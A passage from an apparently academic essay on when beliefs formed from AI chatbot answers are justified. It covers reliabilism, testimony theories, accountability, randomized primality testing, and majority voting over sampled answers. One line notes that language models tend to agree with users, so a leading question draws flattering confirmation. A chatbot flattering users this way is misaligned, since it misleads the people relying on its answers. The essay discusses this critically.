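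He treats random errors separately from systematic ones. If a one-off malfunction causes a serious error, he counts it as bad luck and does not change the assessment of the algorithm's reliability. If the same error recurs when the algorithm is run again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic.

Durán's reply succeeds against the claim that one serious error always shows an algorithm to be unreliable. The face-recognition program can remain a good guide to unmasked faces after it fails on masked ones. The reply is weaker as a general defence of reliabilism, because someone can find a faulty indicator after almost any error. Durán accepts in a footnote that ordinary errors may have the same causes, so his diagnosis does not explain what is special about the serious ones. The diagnosis also tends to come too late. Before anyone thought of pets, a doctor using NarxCare had no way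 to see that an indicator was missing. If the doctor checks the flag against Kathryn's medical history, most of the justification for the doctor's belief comes from that check, and little comes from the program's reliability. Durán describes this remedy as a partial return to a human-centred approach.

His treatment of random errors does not suit chatbots well either. A chatbot that gives "1965" in 11 answers out of 100 is working as its designers intended. If 1965 is wrong, those answers count toward its ordinary error rate, and calling them bad luck would understate that rate.

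Schmidt and Blatt better explain why severity matters. They think that how reliable a belief must be depends on what is at stake. Suppose you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays and decide to pay in a cheque tomorrow instead of queueing today. If being wrong would cost you a small fine, your memory seems good enough for you to know that the bank will be open, but if being wrong would be disastrous, you ought to check. Philosophers still dispute whether practical stakes can affect knowledge in this way. If they can, a false identification reminds people that a face-recognition program may never have been reliable enough to convict anyone, without making the program much less reliable. A program that wrongly matched one face in 10,000 would produce about a hundred false suspects in a search of a million people.

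A single error can also reveal more about a program than the drop in its score suggests. Durán mentions a program meant to tell huskies from wolves that turned out to rely on the snow in the background. Mislabelling one husky in the snow as a wolf barely lowers the program's score. But an investigator who works out why the program made the mistake will stop trusting the score, because it depended on which photographs happened to contain snow. Humphreys is right that such an error can justify withdrawing confidence, and a reliabilist can agree, since the error is evidence that the program is generally less reliable than its test results suggested.

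### Which process?

Durán often defends an algorithm by narrowing the cases in which it counts as reliable. His closing example is BenevolentAI, whose system identified an arthritis drug as a treatment for Covid-19. The drug can harm people with weak immune systems, but Durán says the system is still reliable for everyone else. A defender could make any system look reliable by continuing to exclude the cases where it fails, even though this particular exclusion sounds sensible.

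This is a version of the generality problem, which Goldman raised against his own theory in 1979. Only a type of process can have a reliability, because a single event happens once and cannot be right 80 percent of the time. But every event belongs to many types, and the theory does not specify which one to use when assessing reliability.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can claim tax relief on a desk he bought for working from home, and it answers "yes". The figures below are invented, but they could all be true of the same answer.

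| Description of the process | Cases included | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| This model | All the factual questions people ask it | 95% |
| This model on tax law | All the tax questions people ask it | 80% |
| This model on this prompt | Repeated answers to the man's question | 60% |
| This model answering "yes" to this prompt | Only the answers that say "yes" | 100% or 0% |

Reliability in the last row is always either 0% or 100%, because the law either allows the relief or does not. The same would be true of the third row under greedy decoding. If we judged reliability by the narrowest description of the process, every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified, so reliabilism could no longer explain how a careful person can be wrong. If we used the broadest description, the man would be as justified in believing the chatbot about tax as about the capital of France.

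Goldman thought that people ordinarily describe belief-forming processes broadly, but he could not say exactly how. He tentatively suggested that a process should not be tied to a particular subject matter. He wanted to exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts, which he thought would not produce justified beliefs even if the Pope were infallible. Taken literally, the suggestion would also exclude believing whatever a chatbot says or a kitchen scale shows, so someone who wants to treat AI as an instrument needs a different rule.

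A thermometer's reliability is about the same whether the process is described as "this thermometer" or "this thermometer indoors", provided that the temperature is within its range. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry, medicine and railways, and may be excellent at one and poor at another, so its reliability depends on which questions are counted. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by defining reliability relative to a stated mix of tasks and a stated definition of failure, and by calculating separate figures for particular domains. On this approach, a model has no reliability apart from those choices. The method also assumes that tasks are independent, so it does not cover long conversations or agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

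Even a subject such as medicine may be too broad for judging an AI's reliability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that models have passed medical tests, but that real-world use has revealed limitations. A high exam score is good evidence of how a model answers exam questions, which differ from a worried patient's description of a rash.

The equipment around the model also matters. Reynolds treats the relevant unit as a language model together with whatever records, tools, sensors and reviewers can affect its output on a given task. For example, a laboratory instrument might supply the figure in "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", with staff checking it against known standards. A language model working only from text might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of that kind. Either statement could be true, but an error would likely be caught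 only in the laboratory.

Schmidt and Blatt would also include the person reading the output in the process. They describe a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice might conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses would be more cautious. They argue that, since the belief is what has to be justified, the process includes how the person interprets the label, so the same screen can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

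A sensible compromise is to judge the chatbot by its record on the narrowest type of question that the user can recognise when deciding what to believe and that someone has tested. The man can tell that he is asking about tax, so he should not rely on a 95 percent figure that covers questions of every kind. But he can't narrow the type to tax questions the chatbot gets right, because he doesn't know whether his is one of them. This rule leaves some choices open, and it doesn't cover cases where nobody has tested the chatbot on anything like his question.

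The compromise also would not satisfy Pritchard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which is how often a process succeeds across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one at hand. A good score on tax questions measures global reliability, but the safety Pritchard requires is local.

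### Passing on knowledge without reasons

If a chatbot is an instrument, it is an unusual one, because most of what it measures is other people's writing. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably transmit knowledge that people have already worked out, without access to the reasons that support it. Hila compares this with Pythagoras's theorem, which most people use without ever having followed a proof. They can rely on it because other people have. Hila holds that someone has to understand the reasons, and that language models cannot yet take over that job.

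A chatbot's lack of reasons for its answers is no objection to treating it as an instrument, since a scale has no reasons for its readings either. Hila makes the stronger claim that these models have no access to the facts themselves. That fits a model that answers only from its training text, but it fits less well when a model can write a program, run it, find that a test fails and correct the code. Reynolds gives this as an example of a live check, and nobody needs to have worked out the result beforehand.

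For a question like the station date, though, the chatbot depends on what people have written. Goldman called reasoning conditionally reliable if it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions, so errors that come from false premises don't count against it. A chatbot that passes on what it has learned is at best reliable in this conditional way. If several local histories copied the same wrong date from one another, the chatbot would probably repeat it, even if it reflected its sources accurately.

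Hila thinks that people who accept information without knowing the reasons for it have a duty to keep assessing its source's reliability, and that experts have a duty to understand the reasons in their own fields. Hila worries that dependable chatbots will weaken the incentive to fulfill either duty. People who can get the right answer without understanding it may stop trying to understand, and then fewer people would be able to produce or correct the knowledge that chatbots pass on.

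## The case for judging AI as a testifier

Much of what a chatbot passes on is what people have written, so believing its answers is a little like believing what people say. Philosophers call a statement testimony when someone offers it to others as a reason for belief, whether the speaker is a witness in court or a friend who mentions that the shop is shut. They call the speaker a testifier. If AI systems are testifiers, or close enough, then whether to believe one depends on what justifies believing a person, and epistemologists disagree about that.

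### Why believe what people say?

Reductionism about testimony goes back to David Hume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, reductionists think you are justified in believing a speaker only if you have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. You must also have no good reason to think the claim false. Suppose a friend tells you he has a new puppy. You remember that he told the truth about his earlier pets, because you met them, so you infer that he has a puppy.

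Some reductionists ask only for evidence that people in general tend to speak the truth. Elizabeth Fricker objected that people are good sources on their own taste in music but often bad ones on politics, so a hearer needs evidence about the particular speaker on the particular kind of subject. Her requirement suits chatbots better because their error rates vary so much by topic.

On this view, the woman with the family letters is not justified in believing "1964" if she has never tested the chatbot on station closures. If she has tested it on twenty, she might be. But she presumably checked those twenty in printed railway histories, which are testimony too. C. A. J. Coady raised this problem for reductionism, arguing that hardly anyone has the time or resources to confirm what they are told about history or medicine without relying on someone else's word. A reductionist who rejects her checks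 because they rest on testimony would also have to reject most of what people learn from encyclopaedias. A more lenient reductionist can accept the histories because they agree with old timetables and disused platforms, but then the chatbot can pass the same kind of test.

Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think people have a right to believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Small children learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. Critics reply that this view permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular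 reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be odd.

A chatbot is less familiar than the stranger and more familiar than the aliens. Reid thought the default right to believe testimony rested on dispositions that God or nature gave to human beings, to tell the truth and to believe one another. A chatbot was not given these dispositions, though it learned from the writing of people who were. Even if the right does extend to chatbots, it lapses when the hearer has a reason for doubt, and most users have heard that chatbots make things up. This gives them little reason to doubt a chatbot about the capital of France but much more reason to doubt it about the closure of a village station, so an anti-reductionist who knows about hallucinations will ask for much the same evidence as a reductionist.

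The philosopher Adam Carter is more optimistic, because he thinks users can filter out false answers. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out how much a filter could achieve. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot's answer is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is

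*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time and the user judges correctly 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent (0.54 ÷ 0.58) of what the user believes from it will be true. So a knowledgeable person can get mostly true beliefs from a poor source. But someone who can only guess has a *b* of 0.5, and only 60 percent of what they believe will be true, the same as the chatbot's rate. The woman is roughly in that position with any year between 1955 and 1970. If false answers tend to look more convincing than true ones, and *b* falls to 0.4, the share drops to half. Iizuka points out that nobody yet knows whether the signs people use to spot human falsehoods also work on AI.

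Assurance theorists, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think the warrant comes from the relationship between speaker and hearer. When a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, she is giving you her word. On Hinchman's account, she intends you to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention. Assurance theorists deny that her assurance is evidence, because an assurance has to be given intentionally, whereas a fingerprint is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it.

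If a chatbot has no intentions, it gives no assurance, and an assurance theorist should conclude that the woman has no assurance-based reason to believe "1964". Reynolds similarly concludes that a language model draws on the products of testimony, but no speaker takes responsibility for what it generates.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues for the same conclusion on ethical grounds. People who give their word in a conversation are disposed to take the other person's goals into account and get things right for them, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint undertaking, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return, because otherwise they are mooching off the other party. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them. Almotahari thinks we do not, and infers that they lack it and cannot make assertions.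 The weak point is the claim that we owe them no such respect, which anyone who already thinks AI systems have moral standing would reject. Almotahari allows that people might still learn from language models as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view helps defend beliefs based on a chatbot's output. Suppose Evelyn overhears your friend telling you about the shop. Your friend gave Evelyn no assurance, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as well justified as yours. If the assurance adds nothing to your justification, then lacking one doesn't make a chatbot user's belief less justified.

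### Must an informant believe what they say?

Pritchard argues against trusting a chatbot as one trusts a person, because a trustworthy informant must at least say what they believe to be true. Someone who lies to you but happens to say something true has still betrayed your trust.

Lackey's example of a creationist teacher, which Carter and Nickel give in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, tests the condition. Stella teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. Her faith leads her to believe in creationism, though she recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her.

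Lackey concludes that the children know this, although their teacher does not even believe it. What matters to her is the quality of the words. Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book of that name, reports her view that we can learn from people who don't believe what they are saying, provided that their testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. (Testimony is sensitive if the speaker would not have given it had it been false.)

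Pritchard agrees that the pupils can and should rely on what Stella says, but denies that she is trustworthy. He imagines a pupil who gave up a creationist upbringing because of her inspiring lessons and felt betrayed on finding out that she had only been doing her job. Both philosophers can be right, because Lackey is judging whether the children gain knowledge, while Pritchard is judging whether Stella deserves the kind of trust that people place in one another. So the belief condition alone cannot show that nobody learns anything from a chatbot, which is why Pritchard also needs his argument about safety.

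Paul Faulkner thinks Stella only passes on what other people know, since the biologists behind her books believed what they wrote. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody in the chain believes the claim. Three devout physicists expect an experiment to show no trace of a certain particle, whose existence would contradict their religion. One observes it. The other two repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend the paper for publication, and Stella teaches the finding to an older class. None of the four believes it, yet her students seem to know that the particle exists. If they do, a chain of careful procedures can produce knowledge even when nobody in the chain believes the result, which must be possible for someone to learn from AI.

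Robert Audi's objection is harder to answer. If the children rely on Stella's word alone, her testimony is unsafe, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they can know what she teaches, but their knowledge depends partly on that reason. The same applies to a chatbot, which produces whatever its training favours. Users who have reason to think that its training favours the truth on their kind of question may learn from it, but what they learn also depends partly on that reason.

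Stella also goes to the library and cares whether the evidence supports what she teaches, which a chatbot may not do. A teacher who said whatever sounded like biology could make the same statement about *Homo erectus*, and the class would learn much less from it. For a chatbot to be like Stella, something other than conscience has to keep its answers in line with the evidence, such as a search of the railway archive with a check that the answer matches the document.

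A creationist teacher can understand evolution without believing in it. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), people have to form a view about what a model has understood before they can decide how far to trust it. A doctor consulting an AI model about a puzzling case needs to know whether it has grasped how a disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is only repeating medical language. People have to judge this for each model and each output, whereas Pritchard gives a single answer for all generative AI.

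Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences language models produce mean nothing, a more extreme position than Pritchard's. They hold that only a speaker's intentions can settle whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think language models have no such intentions. Yet they accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from these sentences.

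### Between a thermometer and a witness

Several philosophers have proposed categories for sources that produce sentences but have no mind. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) introduces "quasi-testimony" for machine output that is linguistic, is designed to resemble human testimony closely enough, and conforms to a standard similar to the one for human testimony in the same setting. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies because passengers understand it and hold it to the same standard as an employee's announcement. A heart monitor's trace does not qualify because it isn't language.

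They listed four differences between quasi-testimony and testimony. Machines could not be playful, were confined to scripted contexts, made errors no human would make (one driver's card was charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol) and had no moral worth. The first two no longer hold for chatbots. "1964" certainly resembles testimony, but whether it conforms to the right standard is in dispute, since someone who gives a date is supposed to have some basis for it. Read strictly, the definition implies that a chatbot's invented date is not quasi-testimony at all, so the woman would have to know whether the answer was good before she could classify it.

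Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs formed from sentences that a machine produces. Theories of instruments deal with signs, such as a needle on a fuel gauge, and pay little attention to what a sentence states, while theories of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker. Iizuka objects that Freiman only roughly sketches the category and does not say when a technology-based belief is justified.

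Iizuka prefers to classify beliefs by how the recipient treats the source. People who take an output at face value treat the source as a testifier, and people who interpret the output first treat the source as an instrument. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally treats it as an instrument, concluding that it is about five to two. The woman treats the chatbot as a testifier if she believes that the station closed in 1964, and as an instrument if she concludes only that it probably closed in the 1960s. One advantage of the proposal is that she can change her approach without deciding what the chatbot is. It also fits human sources, since someone who hears a cousin boast about a salary and mentally subtracts a third is treating the cousin as an instrument.

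According to *The Inconsistency Critique*, people who trust AI more on some subjects than others, or adjust their trust based on its track record, are already judging its credibility as a testifier. But drivers also trust a fuel gauge less on a steep hill, so this behavior is compatible with treating AI as either a testifier or an instrument.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much with the questions people face, such as which of two AI systems to believe. Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. As with a scientific model, a conclusion about human witnesses carries over only if the AI shares the features that support that conclusion.

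### Who answers for a wrong answer?

Human testimony usually comes from someone who can be held responsible for it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science depends on this. No member of a large research team can check everything the others did, so scientists have to trust one another, and she notes that many philosophers think such trust is appropriate only toward agents who can be held responsible for carelessness or fraud. Ordinary instruments don't raise this problem, because someone understands them and is responsible for them. When we cross a bridge, she says, we are really trusting the engineers and builders.

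Koskinen thinks some AI systems break this arrangement because they are so fast and complex that nobody, including their developers, can know every step that matters. No one can then take full, informed responsibility for the results. She cites an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. Scientists would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but they could miss a subtler error of the same kind.

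One reply is that the makers can still be held accountable. Freiman and Miller point out that people design, calibrate and maintain instruments under standards of their own, and that a user can hold them to those standards. Koskinen would object that this assumes the makers understand their product, but people are often held accountable for things they do not fully understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists did not explain how it relieves pain until the 1970s. A developer can test a system, publish its error rates, warn users about known faults and compensate the people it misleads. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

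Koskinen accepts that scientists' minds are partly opaque even to them, and that research communities cope by developing methods for catching known kinds of error. But she argues that a scientific claim also needs a public justification that others can examine, whatever went on in its author's head, and that an opaque system may leave nothing to examine. This worry is serious when a classifier's verdict is the only evidence for a claim, but less serious for a station closure, which anyone with access to the archive can look up.

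Someone can be accountable for the system without being accountable for the answer. Sanford Goldberg makes this point about a father who takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C. The thermometer's makers stand behind the product, but nobody has given him their word about that reading. Freiman and Miller reply that people often pass on messages without vouching for them. In their example, a policeman on patrol asks after his wife Betty. A paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour relay the question to her and her answer, "I'm fine", back to him. They are responsible only for passing it on accurately. But their message came from Betty, who knows how she is, whereas if the chatbot made up "1964", that answer didn't come from anyone who knew.

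In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets the obligations that come with its function. Their account does not require the system to have beliefs or take the blame. The function may come from what its designers intended, or from the past successes that explain why people keep using it. For example, a system for detecting tumours ought to detect tumours, and it can be better or worse at that without caring about anyone.

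The account works well for a tool with one clear job. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because people disagree about its function. If that function is to inform people, inventing a date is a failure. But "ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that its function is to produce text that resembles human writing, and a convincing invented date does that. If so, a chatbot could be trustworthy on this account and still give the woman no reason to believe "1964". She would need to know that informing people is part of its function and that it does this well.

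### A novice's evidence about an expert

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Goldman asks how a novice who cannot assess a subject directly can judge between two experts who disagree about it. He finds five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Bell notes that Rico Hauswald has posed the same problem for a person choosing between two AI systems.

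Arguments lose the most value as evidence of expertise when the expert is a machine that argues fluently. Goldman's novice cannot follow the technical reasoning but may notice that one expert keeps answering the other's objections and gets no good answers back. Goldman worried that a quick, smooth reply might reflect debating skill more than knowledge. A chatbot can produce such a reply to any objection in seconds, whichever side it is defending, so the novice learns almost nothing from seeing it win. Arguments still help when the novice can check each step, as with the claims for which Landes recommends chatbots.

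Agreement among sources adds support only when the sources are at least partly independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's slavish followers would repeat whatever the guru said, true or false, so the agreement of a thousand of them adds nothing to the guru's word. Chatbots trained on much the same text may behave like these followers, which is one reason Magnus puts little weight on asking several of them. A historian who arrived at 1964 from railway records would provide stronger support than a second chatbot.

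Credentials can support trust in an AI system, but less strongly than they support trust in a human expert. A medical degree certifies years of supervised work with patients as well as success in exams, so the same exam score is weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a doctor's. A hospital can supply some of the missing evidence by testing a diagnostic program on its own patients.

Evidence of bias is still useful, but it now concerns the developer as much as the system. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, but the company that trained it may profit from pleasing users, and language models do tend to agree with them. If the woman asks "It closed in 1964, didn't it?", a "yes" is weaker evidence than the same date given in reply to a neutral question.

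Of the evidence people use to judge human experts, track records carry over best to AI. Goldman argues that novices can assess a track record because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can assess later. Anyone can check a predicted eclipse by looking up on the day, even though few people can calculate the date. Likewise, someone who follows a chatbot's repair instructions can see whether the boiler starts. Machines are easier to judge this way than people, because a tester can ask a machine ten thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon, far more than a historian would agree to answer.

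## Does randomness make a source unsafe?

Even if a chatbot made only a few errors on ten thousand test questions, someone could object that a random draw produced every answer. The objection depends on the rule that if a system could have produced a different output, nobody should believe a claim merely because that system produced it. One clear exception would refute the rule, and programmers have relied on a good candidate since about 1980.

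### Finding primes by drawing lots

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. All other whole numbers above 1 are composite. Encryption software needs primes hundreds of digits long. Children learn to test for primes by trying every possible divisor up to the square root, but for a number that size this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The Miller–Rabin test looks for something easier to find than a divisor. Gary Miller identified a property that a smaller number can have in relation to the number under test only if the number under test is composite. A smaller number with this property is called a witness, and a computer can check for the property very quickly. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at least three-quarters of the numbers below any composite number above 4 are witnesses.

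The program picks a random number smaller than the one being tested and checks whether it is a witness. If it is, the number being tested is certainly composite. If it isn't, the program picks again, and after a set number of picks without a witness it reports that the number is prime. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 72 of the 90 numbers below it are witnesses, so a single pick misses 20 percent of the time and three picks all miss less than 1 percent of the time. Even for the worst possible composite number, a pick misses with probability at most 1/4, so 20 independent picks all miss with probability at most (1/4)^20, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

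That is the probability that a composite number passes, which differs from the probability that a number that passes is composite. If only one in 700 of the numbers a program tries is prime, the latter probability could be as high as one in 1.6 billion. People rarely have such strong support for what they believe on someone else's word.

The randomness also keeps the program from being wrong about certain numbers every time. If the program tried only the number 2 instead of picking at random, it would always report that 2,047 is prime, though it is 23 × 89. With random picks, Rabin's limit keeps the chance of error tiny for 2,047, as it does for every other composite number.

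### Why mathematicians still want a proof

Mathematicians use the test to find primes for encryption, but they don't accept it as establishing that a number is prime. The computer scientist David Harel joked that very probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematical truth. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic grounds for this refusal, meaning none related to reaching the truth and avoiding error. His *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) takes the argument further.

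His main point is that people make mistakes in proofs too. Trial division, the method children learn, proves that a number is prime if someone carries it out correctly. But it takes far more calculations than the random test, and any of them could go wrong. Caution about error therefore cannot explain why mathematicians accept trial division and reject the random test, since the total chance of a wrong conclusion can be higher with trial division.

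Fallis argues that proofs are not necessarily more reliable in the long run just because anyone can go back and check them, since checking often fails. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's supposed proof that four colours are enough for any map. Someone who doubts the random test can also check it, by running it again with fresh random numbers.

A further worry is that computers usually produce their "random" numbers by a formula. In *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, a message to a mathematics mailing list, Fallis suggested that mathematicians who reject the test for this reason should probably also suspend judgement on the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, because that proof relies on scientific facts about how processors work.

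The philosopher Kenny Easwaran found a better reason for mathematicians' refusal to accept probabilistic proofs. A colleague who is handed an ordinary proof can check it without relying on anyone's word. A colleague who is handed a list of 20 numbers that aren't witnesses has to trust that nobody chose them for that reason. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis acknowledged that this exposed a gap in his argument, because he had considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians. Easwaran's point explains why a journal might insist on a proof, but it does not show that the person who ran the test should doubt the result.

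In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami objects more directly. He compares the primality test to an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three-quarters are black. Someone draws 20 balls, putting each one back, and all are white. If they knew from this that every ball is white, they could deduce that the next one will not be black. Hamami thinks that would be like knowing from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose, which most epistemologists say is impossible. He concludes that the test lets us know only that the number is very probably prime.

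The comparison with the lottery is imperfect. Someone who thinks only about the odds has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses. But if the urn contained any black balls, it would contain many, and 20 draws would almost certainly have turned one up. Hamami accepts that the primality test tracks the truth in this way but denies that it gives knowledge. He says his argument concerns only knowledge and leaves room for justified belief. Justified belief is enough to refute the general rule, because the rule forbids belief.

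### Asking five times

Nobody has proved a theorem like Rabin's for chatbots. His limit on the error rate holds for every composite number, while a chatbot that is right about 90 percent of stations might be right about one station 99 percent of the time and never right about another. This matters because repeating a question helps only if the errors vary from one answer to the next.

Suppose a chatbot has a 90 percent chance of giving the right year for any station, with independent errors each time. If someone asks five times and takes the majority answer, it is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong, so it is right at least 99.1 percent of the time.

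Now suppose a second chatbot is also right 90 percent of the time overall, but its errors are distributed differently. It always gives the wrong year for 8 percent of stations, perhaps because a popular website misprinted the dates, and is right about 97.8 percent of the time on the rest. A user who asks one question about each station would see no difference between the two chatbots, but voting affects them very differently.

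| Answers per question | Right, if errors are independent | Right, if the chatbot always misses 8% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 92.0% |

No number of votes will take the second chatbot past 92 percent, because the remaining errors are systematic.

Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. In the toy example at temperature 1, the model draws "1964" with probability 0.84 and "1965" with probability 0.11. If the station closed in 1965, someone who asks once has about one chance in nine of getting the right year. Someone who asks five times and takes the majority answer will get 1964 about 97 percent of the time. Voting favours the model's most probable answer, so it helps only when that answer is correct.

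Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly can reduce the error that comes from variation in its answers. Error that stays the same each time is more dangerous, because a user who asks only the chatbot can't tell a consistently wrong answer from a consistently right one.

### One percent a step

A small error rate seems to matter much more in long tasks. If a system has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this kind of arithmetic to argue that systems that write one word at a time cannot stay reliable over long outputs, since each word is another chance to go wrong.

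The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that nothing corrects the system's mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with a few more.

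Meyerson and colleagues changed three things:

- They gave each move to a separate call to the model, which received only the information it needed for that move. Nothing from the earlier moves could distract it.
- They drew several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was a set number of votes ahead of every other answer.
- They discarded answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have gone wrong in its reasoning. They hoped this would remove errors that several answers might share.

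The voting does most of the work in their calculations. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right, and *k* the lead that an answer needs to win. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*).

With *p* at 0.99 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the system would finish the whole puzzle without a mistake only about a third of the time. With a lead of four, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance of finishing without a mistake rises to about 99 percent. Reaching a lead of four usually takes only four answers per move. Without voting, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be a decimal with more than 4,500 zeros before its first nonzero digit.

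The real system completed all the moves without an error, using fairly small models. So a process can draw at random millions of times and still get every step right.

The experiment had unusually favourable conditions, though. The researchers had already divided the task into steps, and they say that automating this division is an open question. Two answers counted as agreeing only if they matched exactly, which makes agreement easy to check for a move such as "disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 2" but not for a paragraph of history. The right answer also had to be likely at each step, and no wrong answer could be more likely. When *p* is below one half, the formula shows that a longer vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

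Those conditions depend on whether models fail at long tasks through random slips or through something systematic. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test that gave models an explicit method for the Towers of Hanoi, with shuffled labels on the disks so that they could not recite a memorised solution. As the task grew longer, their failures fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. This is evidence that the failures came from random slips rather than the collapse of reasoning some researchers had seen in similar failures, at least on a puzzle where the model has been given the method. The woman with the letters has no comparable method for finding a closure date, and she cannot tell whether "1964" is the kind of mistake that voting would remove.

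### How easy is an easy possibility?

None of this answers Pritchard directly, because he already grants that a chatbot is usually right. He objects that its answers could easily have been false. A defender of the general rule might apply his idea to sampling and argue that any answer that depends on a random draw is unsafe, because the program could just as easily have drawn a different number.

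Whether a belief is safe depends on what "easily" means. Physicists think that chance plays a part in almost everything, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio (2009) consider what this implies for safety in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. Someone drops a marble indoors and believes that it will land on the floor. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that it will pass through the floor instead. On the principle that anything with a chance above zero is an easy possibility, the belief is unsafe, and nobody ever knows where a falling marble will land. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this principle "disastrous" for knowledge of a future that involves chance.

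The principle would give equally bad results for instruments and memory. The cook's kitchen scale would be unsafe because electrical noise might, very rarely, make a reading wrong by 50 grams. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a person whose memory has a tiny chance, in each interval of time, of replacing a true belief with a false one. Most people's memories are probably worse than that. Even the newspaper where Pritchard's reader finds the lottery result would be unsafe, because a misprint is always possible.

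The natural response is to ignore very small chances of error, but then a good enough sampler is safe too. If a system would give the wrong year in one draw out of a hundred million, someone who ignores chances of that size in a newspaper has no reason to count them against the system. The woman's toy chatbot is still unsafe because its chance of error is large, with about 16 draws in a hundred naming some other year. Developers or users can often reduce that chance.

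Ignoring small chances also leads to a puzzle that Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think is more serious. Suppose a huge number of people each drop one marble, and each believes it will land on the floor. The chance that any particular marble goes through the floor is tiny, but with enough marbles it becomes very likely that at least one will. Something very likely could surely happen easily, so at least one of these people could easily be wrong, and that person doesn't know where their marble will land. Since everyone is in the same position, it seems that nobody knows, and that each of them would have known if they had been the only one dropping a marble.

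They discuss several ways out:

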